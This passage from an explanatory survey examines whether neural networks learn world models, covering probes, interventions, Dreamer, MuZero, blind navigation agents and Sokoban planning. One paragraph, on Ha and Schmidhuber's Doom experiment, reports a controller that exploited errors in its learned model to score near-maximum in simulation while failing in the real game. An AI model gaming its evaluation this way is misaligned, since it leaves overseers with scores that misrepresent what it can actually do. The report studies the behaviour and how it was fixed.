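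By the same reasoning, the months fall in a circle. They stayed in the right order even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also vary with the season.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of a published result word co-occurrence statistics could explain. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used linear probes to predict the coordinates of nearly 40,000 places from the internal activations of Llama-2 language models. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which summarise a word's usual neighbours and are the same in every sentence. He scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The static vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59, and a Llama-2 model scored about 0.88. When he gave places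 with the same name separate vectors, the static score rose to 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2 on the same places.

Most of what remained came from getting the country right. Guessing the average location of a place's true country gives about 0.96. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every set of vectors and activations he tested did worse on that continent than a guess at its average location. Llama-2 was still more precise, with a typical error of 758 kilometres against 2,448, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack models of the world.

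His results are compatible with Llama-2 having learned something. A place name on its own contains no word counts, so the network must have learned which words go together from its training text. But the static vectors show that this knowledge is enough to produce much of the result, so readable coordinates are poor evidence that the network learned anything more.

### Hidden states in a window of readings

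A similar problem affects networks that learn from physical measurements. The state of a pendulum consists of its angle and its velocity. If a sensor reports only the bob's horizontal position, one reading doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging, but two readings in a row do.

The mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this. Take a smooth system with $n$ variables, let $F$ move it forward one step, and let $\alpha$ be a sensor that reports a single number. The window

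$$\big(\alpha(x),\ \alpha(F(x)),\ \dots,\ \alpha(F^{2n}(x))\big)$$

contains $2n+1$ readings, and for almost any choice of sensor it determines the full state $x$. The statement of the theorem in *PhyxMamba* (2025) gives the same condition, that the number of readings must exceed twice the number of dimensions. The set of possible windows is a stretched and bent copy of the set of possible states, with no two states folded together.

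If a network learns to predict the sensor's next reading and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in its activations, the speed may already have been in the input. Li and colleagues use the theorem to make this point. The fair baseline is a probe on the same window of past readings the network received, not just the latest one.

The network may still have done useful work. The copy of the state described by Takens's theorem can be so distorted that a linear probe on the raw window fails. If a linear probe on the activations succeeds, the network has undone the distortion. The theorem also leaves out noise, as *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024) points out, but a network that takes input from a real sensor must separate the signal from the errors.

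### Interventions

Even a probe that beats every baseline can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. To test whether it does, the engineers could change the activations so that the decoded position moves from the hall to the bedroom while the camera still shows the hall, then see whether the robot turns as it would in the bedroom. They would also need to try random changes of the same size, since almost any disturbance might make the robot turn.

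Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a demanding version of this test on an explicit dynamics model, a network that predicts the motion of two discs colliding in a box. Its internal state consists of 192 numbers. They tested whether changing one disc's velocity inside the network would change the predicted future to match. From pairs of training examples that differed only in that velocity, they derived an edit confined to four directions in activation space. They applied it once and let the network predict the next 12 steps without new observations. The predictions followed the simulator's altered paths closely enough to meet criteria they had set in advance, including comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

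Edits to a disc's position failed those controls. Since collisions depend on where the discs are, the network presumably uses their positions in some way, and the failure probably reflects the editing method more than the network. Li and colleagues point out that an edit at one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, may not be enough, because several layers may read and update the same information. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence, much like a failed probe. A successful intervention can also mislead, because the edit may push the activations into combinations that never arise in normal use.

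Richens and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. The robot passes the bedroom test only if it responds to an altered internal position as it should respond to a real change of position. This assumes that the robot acts well when something from outside changes its situation. But Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must already have a causal model. Using consistent behaviour under intervention to prove that an agent has a model of the world therefore risks circular reasoning.

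The objection is sound against anyone who assumes that the network responds consistently. It is weaker against an experiment, where the network can respond inconsistently, as it did in the failed position edits. The objection does show that the test is too narrow for the conclusion. A few successful edits establish that the network uses a state representation in those cases, but the theorem requires a far wider range of changes for a causal model.

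Richens and colleagues also note that when people choose in advance what a probe should look for, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Control tasks and input baselines reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it.

### Changed environments

Researchers can also change the environment instead of the activations, so that a model and a shortcut would lead to different behaviour. If they block the usual doorway to the bedroom, a robot that relies on a memorised series of turns will not get there, but one that plans its route from a good floor plan can go round through the kitchen.

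Changing the inputs can also correct the interpretation of a probe. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. Accuracy for a classifier on the network's final activations fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, which is close to chance. On full-length reviews one extra word hardly mattered, but ten copies had the same effect as one did on the sentences. The final activations evidently tracked the tone of the most recent text more than the writer's overall opinion. When they averaged the activations over the whole text, the extra word made little difference. So the network did have information about the writer's attitude, but its final activations were a less reliable guide to it than the original accuracy suggested.

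This kind of test rules out only the shortcuts that the change would break. The robot that copes with a blocked doorway may just be following walls, and it would take a second test to find out. A more direct test of a network's inductive bias is to train it a little further on small new datasets and see which patterns it adopts.

Richens and colleagues argue that giving an agent new goals in a familiar environment is a less demanding test than changing the environment, because the agent doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Suppose a hall lamp and a fan always come on together. Until someone unplugs one of them, a robot can predict and plan around both without representing whether the lamp's switch controls the fan or the fan's switch controls the lamp.

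## What do systems built to predict their surroundings learn?

Designers who build an explicit world model into a system know that the system has one, but researchers still have to find out what the model has learned. It might predict camera frames well but fail to track the one object that matters for the task, or predict rewards well but leave out most of the scene.

### Predicting in a compressed form

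Zhu distinguishes explicit models that predict the next observation from those that predict a latent state, a shorter list of numbers that the system calculates from its observations. A camera frame has thousands of pixels, most of which hardly matter to a cleaning robot, so a latent state can be much cheaper to predict. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the usual design as four parts:

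$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

In a robot vacuum cleaner, $x_t$ would be the current camera frame and $a_{t-1}$ the last motor command. The first part updates a running memory, $h_t$. The encoder combines this memory with the new frame to give the latent state $z_t$. The predictor predicts that latent state from the memory alone. The decoder turns the latent state back into a picture. The sign $\sim$ means that a part outputs probabilities and the system draws a value from them, since the future may be uncertain.

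Training reduces two errors: the gap between the predictor's guess and the encoder's result, and the gap between the decoded picture and the real frame. Reducing the second error requires the latent states to retain information about the frame. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) warn of a degenerate solution in which latent states are trivial to predict because they contain no information about the input, as would happen if the encoder gave every frame the same latent state.

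Once trained, the system can run without its camera by feeding each guess $\hat z_t$ back in, along with an action, in place of the encoder's output. Researchers call this sequence of predictions a rollout. An agent can use rollouts to plan, or its designers can use them to train the policy.

### Practising inside the predictions

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried a modest and an ambitious use of this design in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. The modest one was a car racing game seen from above. One network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, and a second predicted the next 32 from the current ones and the action. Both learned from 10,000 runs in which the car acted at random, and neither received the reward. A very simple controller then learned to steer, accelerate and brake. According to a longer version of the paper, the two networks had about 4.8 million adjustable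 numbers between them, and the controller had 867.

With only the compressed frame as input, the controller wobbled along the track and scored 632 on average. When it also received the predicting network's memory, it scored 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The controller used the network's activations only as extra input and never ran a rollout, so training to predict had evidently produced something useful for driving. Some of the gain may have come from remembering earlier frames rather than anticipating later ones.

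Ha and Schmidhuber trained a model of a Doom level in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. They then trained a controller entirely inside the model's predictions and moved it to the real game. It survived for 1,092 time steps on average, well over the 750 required.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's first attempts, the controller learned to exploit the model's mistakes. It found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, and it could extinguish fireballs that began to form by moving in certain ways. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber fixed the problem by raising the model's temperature, which made its predictions more random and so harder to exploit. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller scored 2,086 inside the model, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, no better than random movement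 (210). The successful controller was trained at a temperature of 1.15 and scored only 918 inside the model.

The Doom model couldn't keep track of how many monsters there were, but the controller could still learn to dodge using it once it could no longer rely on the model's errors. The low-temperature result, however, shows how misleading a model can be when a policy using it seeks out situations unlike the training data.

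### Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents, developed largely at Google DeepMind, that learn mainly from rollouts. The third version has the four parts above, plus a predictor of reward, an "actor" network that chooses actions, and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor practises on predicted sequences of 16 steps, with the critic's estimate used for any reward after that. Hafner and colleagues ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and mazes. In Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world, it learned without human examples to find diamonds, which requires obtaining 12 items in sequence. The designers made this easier by making blocks break faster and letting the agent craft tools with a single command.

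The current version, Dreamer 4, trains without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It learned a model of the game from these recordings and trained its policy inside that model. The researchers then placed it in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds, where it saw only pixels and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of the worlds and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent that only imitated the recordings, starting from a large pretrained vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. The diamond rate is low, but a human player needs about 24,000 actions to find one, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone.

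Practice inside the model improved on imitation, so its predictions must have been accurate enough to show which actions work. Hafner and colleagues also tested the predictions more directly by having a person play inside the model. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat or using a furnace. In Oasis, the best of the earlier Minecraft models compared, the person completed only five. When the player put down a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon added large structures that nobody had built.

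The mistake in Oasis resembles that of the vacuum cleaner that learned from its owner's suction settings. In recordings of people playing Minecraft, someone who places a few blocks in a row usually goes on to build something, so a model can predict the recordings well by completing the building. That prediction is wrong when a player stops after a few blocks. The designers of Dreamer 4 took precautions against such errors. For instance, they told the policy which task it was pursuing but kept this information from the part that predicts the next frame. Otherwise the model might have learned that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and shown the policy diamonds regardless of what it did.

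Dreamer 4 learned the effects of actions from relatively few examples. When Hafner and colleagues gave it mouse and keyboard commands for only 100 hours of the video, its predictions still achieved at least 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the commands, by two measures of picture accuracy. In another test, they supplied commands only for the Overworld, the part of Minecraft with forests and oceans. The model then predicted the effects of commands in the Nether and the End, which look completely different, with 76 and 80 per cent of the benefit. Its training did include plenty of video from those regions, though, and an earlier model trained without any Nether video did poorly there. So the model applied what it had learned about the controls to places whose appearance it had already learned from video.

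The model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into other objects. However much it has learned about how Minecraft works, its representation of the current state of a particular world is patchy.

### Looking for the ball

Researchers can check what such a model represents with the probes and interventions described in the last section. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this for two explicit models of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols, one for each square of a four-by-four grid, and predicts the next symbols with a transformer. DIAMOND starts from random noise and gradually turns it into the next frame, as many image generators do. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames from Breakout and as many from Pong, and took the true positions from the game's memory. For Breakout, the best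 linear probes achieved these values of $R^2$, where 1 is perfect:

| Probe on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a linear probe can read both directly from the pixels. By Li and colleagues' definition, neither counts as learned, but the ball's position does, because the same kind of probe can't find it in the raw frame. The contrast in the table exaggerates this achievement a little, because a probe that ignored its input could score about zero. The pixel probe's −1.31 therefore reflects a poor fit as well as a lack of readable information.

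In IRIS, frames are turned into symbols before any prediction, and probes at that stage already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer's ten layers added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the first part handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change. This is plausible, but probes on single frames can't confirm it because they don't test for the ball's speed or direction.

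Both models did much better at Pong, where linear probes scored 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball. Zhang attributes this to Pong's simpler picture, which has no bricks. Training may also have done little to make the models represent the ball's height in Breakout precisely. The ball covers very few pixels, so misplacing it adds little to the error of a model trained to reproduce frames, although a player who misplaces it loses. When Zhang removed the 16 symbols one at a time, IRIS's predictions worsened most without the one that covered the score and some of the bricks.

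Zhang also intervened on IRIS in Breakout, by pushing one layer's activations along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97, and pushes along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball's. The experiment is too weak to establish Zhang's conclusion that the network uses these representations. Zhang reports no comparison with pushes in random directions, and measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit had put it.

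Chen and Liu (2026) make the related point in *Compact but Moving* that an immediate change in output doesn't show that a model can sustain the altered future. They followed up Liu and Chen's experiment with the two colliding discs. One step after they edited a disc's velocity, at most 14 per cent of the resulting difference still lay in the four directions used for the edit. But when they calculated where the network's own dynamics would carry those directions, the new set accounted for at least 87 per cent of the difference. Some movement is expected, because a disc with a different velocity soon has a different position too. The result is better evidence than Zhang's that an explicit model uses a state representation, though it comes from a far simpler environment than Breakout.

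### MuZero and value equivalence

DeepMind's MuZero has no decoder. It turns an observation into a latent state, predicts the next latent state from an action, and searches through possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. But its training never compares a predicted state with a real one. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe the training error as the sum of three terms over several predicted steps:

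$$
L = \sum_{k} \Big[\ell_{\text{reward}}^{(k)} + \ell_{\text{policy}}^{(k)} + \ell_{\text{value}}^{(k)}\Big]
$$

MuZero's training error has three parts. The first compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received. The second compares the predicted choice of action with the one MuZero's search arrived at. The third concerns the value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for slightly less. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, nothing else enters the error, so the predicted latent states have no target of their own. They can contain anything that helps with the three predictions.

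The theory behind this is value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same answers about reward, even if they disagree about everything else. Let $P$ and $r$ be the true probabilities and rewards, let $\tilde P$ and $\tilde r$ be the model's, and let $v(s')$ be the value of the next state. For a policy $\pi$, the model has to satisfy

$$
\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]
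$$

in every state $s$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

Suppose the left door in the hall leads to the bedroom, but the vacuum cleaner's model predicts that it leads to the study. If both rooms are equally dusty and have a value of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the model still correctly predicts that going left is worth 9. Once the owner sweeps the study and its value drops to 2, the model predicts that going left is worth 1.8, and the vacuum cleaner may avoid the bedroom even though it is still dusty.

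A model that has to be right for both ways of valuing the rooms must distinguish one room from the other. In general, each policy and value function added to the requirement rules out more wrong models, and in the limit, where the model must serve every possible task, only the true one remains. A model that has to serve only one task can therefore be very inaccurate.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) applies this theory to MuZero. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives the right long-run value for each policy in a set. The paper reports a proof that a simplified form of MuZero's training error puts an upper limit on how far a model falls short of this standard, so a low enough error would guarantee value equivalence for those policies.

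Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the agents' learned models predicted with those that the real environment gave. Predictions one or two steps ahead were accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps, even when the agent followed the same policy that had produced its training data.

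The model did worse on policies it had not been trained on. In tests of every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the game, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the two control problems, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. A model like this can't do much to help an agent find a better policy, because it doesn't predict that the policy is better.

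To test how much MuZero's learned model could contribute by itself, researchers let it search without its usual preference for actions that the trained policy favours. They also removed its learned value estimates, so the search had to rely on rollouts. The search had some success on the pole problem but failed completely on the spacecraft problem and Breakout, although it worked on both when given the true rules. The usual preference therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

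He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a better way to represent values and policies. They tested three small environments, so their findings may not carry over to chess or Go, where MuZero matched the best programs. But the findings do show that a component designed as a dynamics model can support excellent play and still be unreliable at predicting what would happen if the agent did something unusual.

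It is unclear whether reconstructing the scene would have helped. He and colleagues think it might when data are scarce, because a whole frame gives the network more to learn from than a single reward. Dreamer's designers found some support for this when they prevented either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state, and performance turned out to depend mostly on reconstruction. The third version of Dreamer also outscored MuZero on Atari with much less computation, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to reconstruction. LeCun's objection still has force, since a network trained to reconstruct a scene has to model irrelevant details, such as the folds of a curtain, and may, as Breakout suggests, neglect small but important objects, such as the ball.

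### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

In all these systems, part of the training error measures how well the system predicts. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, removed that part. They gave an agent a component that takes the previous observation and the last action and outputs a new observation. At each step, the agent received the real observation with probability $p$ and the component's output otherwise, with nothing to indicate which it was. Training adjusted the policy and the component together, only to increase the reward. The component falls between an explicit and an implicit model, because the researchers built it into the agent to serve as a model but did not train it directly to predict accurately.

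The agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and keep it upright. It managed this even when it saw only a tenth of the real frames, and about half the time when it saw a twentieth. To test whether the component had learned to predict, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then tried them on the real cart. Some could swing up the pole and balance it briefly. This worked more often with components from agents that had seen very few real frames. When the agent could see most frames, the component didn't learn the dynamics, because the agent didn't need them. This fits Andy Clark's expectation that inner models appear when a task concerns things the senses don't currently supply.

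The predictions were wrong in ways that hardly affected the agent's performance. In one of the learned models, the pole came to rest at a slant. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model predicted the next view reliably only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the agent to get around. In a car racing game, the model tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

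What the network learned also depended on its design. In the grid world, a network designed to treat all parts of the view alike often learned to make recognisable predictions. A larger network without this design learned a mapping that Freeman and colleagues couldn't interpret, yet its agents scored almost as well. Having to fill in missing observations can therefore produce a predictor or some other signal that the policy learns to use.

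Freeman and colleagues conclude that most tasks don't require a complete model of the world. A built-in model may therefore keep only what its own task needs, which limits its reuse for other tasks. Reuse is one of the main attractions of having a model. Oh argues that an agent can learn how its environment works once and then apply that knowledge to new goals. But if a vacuum cleaner's model learned only to predict how much dust it would collect, it might not represent the keys on the carpet, and then it couldn't help the owner find them. A model trained to reproduce the camera image would be more likely to represent the keys, provided they took up enough pixels.

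## Do agents trained only by reward form maps and plans?

Some agents trained only by reward do form maps and plans. The best evidence comes from agents that navigate unfamiliar houses and agents that solve box-pushing puzzles. Their designers gave them no component for mapping or prediction and did not directly train them to do either, so any model inside them is implicit and formed because it helped them earn reward. Researchers have also found look-ahead in chess networks, but those networks learned partly by imitating a search program.

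### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

By the early 2020s, several reward-trained agents could navigate new buildings well without a built-in map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether such agents build their own maps, and removed nearly every other way of finding a goal. Their agent moved through virtual copies of real houses with no camera and no sense of touch. At each step it received its position, its heading and the goal's coordinates, all measured from its starting point. It could go forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Its network was recurrent, meaning it carried some activations from one step to the next as a memory.

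The agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1 per cent of attempts in houses it had never entered. Without memory, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as its memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000, in which it travelled 89 metres on average.

Following walls could explain some of the agent's success, but not all of it. The agent spent most of its time beside walls, and a simple program can reach a goal by heading straight for it and following any wall in the way. Wijmans and colleagues compared the agent with a program of this kind that was always told whether left or right was the better way round. They scored each attempt by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, with zero for a failure. The program always reached the goal but scored only 46 per cent, while the agent scored 62.9 per cent without this help.

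To find out what was in the memory, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent then tried to reach the same goal from the same starting point. It scored 85.0 per cent, mostly by leaving out the first agent's detours. The gain from 62.9 exaggerates the effect of the memory, since the transplant improved on two fairer controls by 13 points. In these, the second agent began with either an empty memory or one that an untrained network had formed along the same route. Even so, the transplanted memory worked equally well for the return journey, where a memorised series of turns would have been little use, and some of the shortcuts crossed parts of the house that the first agent had not visited.

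Wijmans and colleagues also tried to extract a map directly. They trained a separate network to turn the agent's final memory into a floor plan seen from above, with each cell marked as free or blocked, for places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. If $P$ is the predicted free area and $T$ the true one, the score is the area they share divided by the area that either covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

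The average score was 32.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for the memory of an untrained network that had travelled the same paths. Training had evidently improved the memory, but some of the map came from the decoder. When the agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The blind agent had touched only the first wall, so the decoder must have added the second from what it had learned about houses in general. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the memory is not sufficient for such predictions. The agent also received its position at every step, and a list of those positions would reveal a good deal of the free floor. The transplant is better evidence of a map than the drawings, because another agent could use the memory to get around.

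This map is a selective state representation. When Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover where the agent had been earlier, the decoders made larger errors for loops that had led nowhere. The agent's memory also kept track of collisions. The agent had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when a forward command moved it less than usual. A linear probe detected collisions from the memory with 98 per cent accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 per cent.

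The same kind of agent does not always learn a map. When Wijmans and colleagues trained one in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. They also tried to decode maps from agents with a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects in front of it, and found no convincing evidence of maps. They suspect that a map forms only if the task has no easier solution. This fits Andy Clark's expectation that systems do without inner models when their senses supply what they need, and it suggests that the success of sighted agents is little evidence of whether they have maps.

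### The dispute over grid cells

The blind agents received their position, whereas an animal in the dark has to work it out by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells that seem to take part in this. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported units with a similar pattern in an artificial network, which suggested that training and evolution had produced the same kind of map.

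The result is weaker evidence about reward than it may appear, because reward did not produce the grid-like units. As Wijmans and colleagues point out, the network developed them when its designers trained it directly on path integration. A second network, trained by reward, then used this representation to navigate.

*No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete, 2022) questions whether training on path integration by itself produces grid-like units, arguing that they depend on particular choices by the designers. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the exchange that followed, which included a rebuttal of the rebuttal and two further replies.

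The most important choice concerns what the network has to output. Designers often ask for the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one spot in the room, rather than for coordinates. The obvious way to simulate a place cell is a smooth bump that falls off with the distance $d$ from its spot. Many of the networks that developed hexagonal grids had a different target, a narrow bump minus a wider, shallower one:

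$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma_1^2} - c\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma_2 > \sigma_1,\quad 0 < c < 1$$

This gives a peak surrounded by a trough. A set of such targets favours activations that repeat at one spacing, and if activations can't be negative, the best repeating pattern is hexagonal. So the designers had unintentionally built much of the grid into the training target. Dorrell and Whittington report that real place cells fit the simple bump better, and that many realistic choices of place cell produce no grids in these networks.

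They are less worried that the networks need careful tuning, since a brain might be tuned in the same way. They also have their own theory to defend, in which grid cells are a good code for position that makes path integration easy. They conclude from the wider literature that networks develop grids fairly reliably if they have to integrate a path and encode position while keeping their activations low and non-negative. But they say researchers still don't know exactly which constraints are necessary, and mention concerns that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks that have nothing to do with space, so the pattern is weak evidence of a map.

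It is also unclear whether the networks use their grids. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which path-integrating networks could track their position without the grid units. Other units, which respond in parallel bands across the room, appeared to do the tracking. Like the sentiment neuron, a grid unit may stand out without contributing much to the network's performance. The networks still represent position, but their designers trained them to output it, so it would not count as an emergent model under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

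### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid and onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless move can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. For this reason, researchers often use the game to study planning.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues described DRC, a model-free agent that rivals or beats MuZero at Sokoban even though it has no explicit dynamics model. It also solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before its first move. Both results suggest planning, but a large set of learned reactions might also produce them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the agent's internals to test whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates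 them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

The agent's network has three recurrent layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the eight-by-eight board. The designers therefore built in the layout of the board, but not the rules of the game.

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They labeled the squares after the agent had finished a level, because the labels depend on what it went on to do. A linear probe given only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both facts far better than a linear probe on the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes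 that led boxes to targets, though some routes had a gap.

Any network that is about to move left will contain some information about moving left, so a readable route is not necessarily a plan. But the routes also changed as a plan would. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more rounds of calculation on an unchanged board. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those rounds. In some levels, the first route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it.

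They then tested whether the agent used the routes. They designed 25 levels of each of two types and rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each type. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in the other it could push a box to its target by a short or a long path. Left alone, it took the short one. To change this, Bush and colleagues altered the activations $g_{x,y}$ for chosen squares:

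$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of 32 weights that the probe uses to recognise label $k$. They added the weights for "never" along the short path, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they added random numbers of the same overall size. The success rates, in per cent, were:

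| Layer | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though for the agent's path their success varied widely between sets of random numbers. Disturbing the short path in almost any way apparently puts the agent off it some of the time. The probe's weights still did much better in every case except the first layer's box routes, where the advantage was 25 points. The box results are more relevant here because a box's route describes how the environment will change, while the agent's route describes only its own future movements.

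### The rules of movement in the weights

A stored route is not a dynamics model, because an agent could in principle recall a suitable route without calculating what each push does. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a calculation of what pushes do in the weights of another agent of the same design.

The 32 numbers per square in each of the three layers make 96 "channels". Each channel covers the whole board with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that 20 stood for pushing a box in a particular direction, ten for the agent's own steps and 29 for combinations of these. A high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can read this without training a probe, which removes much of the doubt about whether the model is in the agent or in the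 probe.

The network calculates each square's next activations from the square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. In a "push right" channel, these weights pass activation from each square to the one on its right, where the push would move a box. The weights contain a similar shift for each of the other three directions. These shifts are the part of a dynamics model that gives a box's new position from its current position and the action.

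The agent finds its route by applying these shifts repeatedly. Activation starts next to the boxes and spreads forward, while other weights apply the shifts in reverse and spread activation back from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. If a route runs into an obstacle, the same weights carry the negative values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can develop. If two good routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

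Several tests support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels erased. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other agents, trained from different random starting weights, had learned similar mechanisms.

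Their results also show how a probe can mislead in a network that does have a model. Editing the channels for the agent's steps changed its next action 53.2 per cent of the time, while edits based on a probe did so only 20.7 per cent of the time. The probe had given weight to channels that merely varied along with the relevant ones. For box pushes the gap was small, 86.3 against 82.5 per cent.

The agent's model covers very little beyond where things end up and what blocks them. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They also found that the activations along a route do not reflect its length, although the agent loses a little reward with every move. The agent prefers short routes only because they are the first to connect a box with a target. Still, this small model is probably correct about causes. The board is fully visible and a push always has the same effect,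 so nothing hidden can influence both the agent's choice and its outcome, the way the weather did in the suction logs. Bush and colleagues give a few examples in which walls appear or vanish during a level and the decoded route changes accordingly. These examples are consistent with an agent that calculates its routes instead of recalling them, but they are too few to establish that it has a causal model.

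### Chess networks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself without human games, but not quite from reward alone. Before each move in training, a search procedure used the network's suggestions to explore possible continuations. The network then learned to match the search's choices and to predict who would win. Chess networks of this type can therefore show whether a network that imitates the results of looking ahead learns to look ahead by itself, which is easier to learn than the Sokoban agent's plans.

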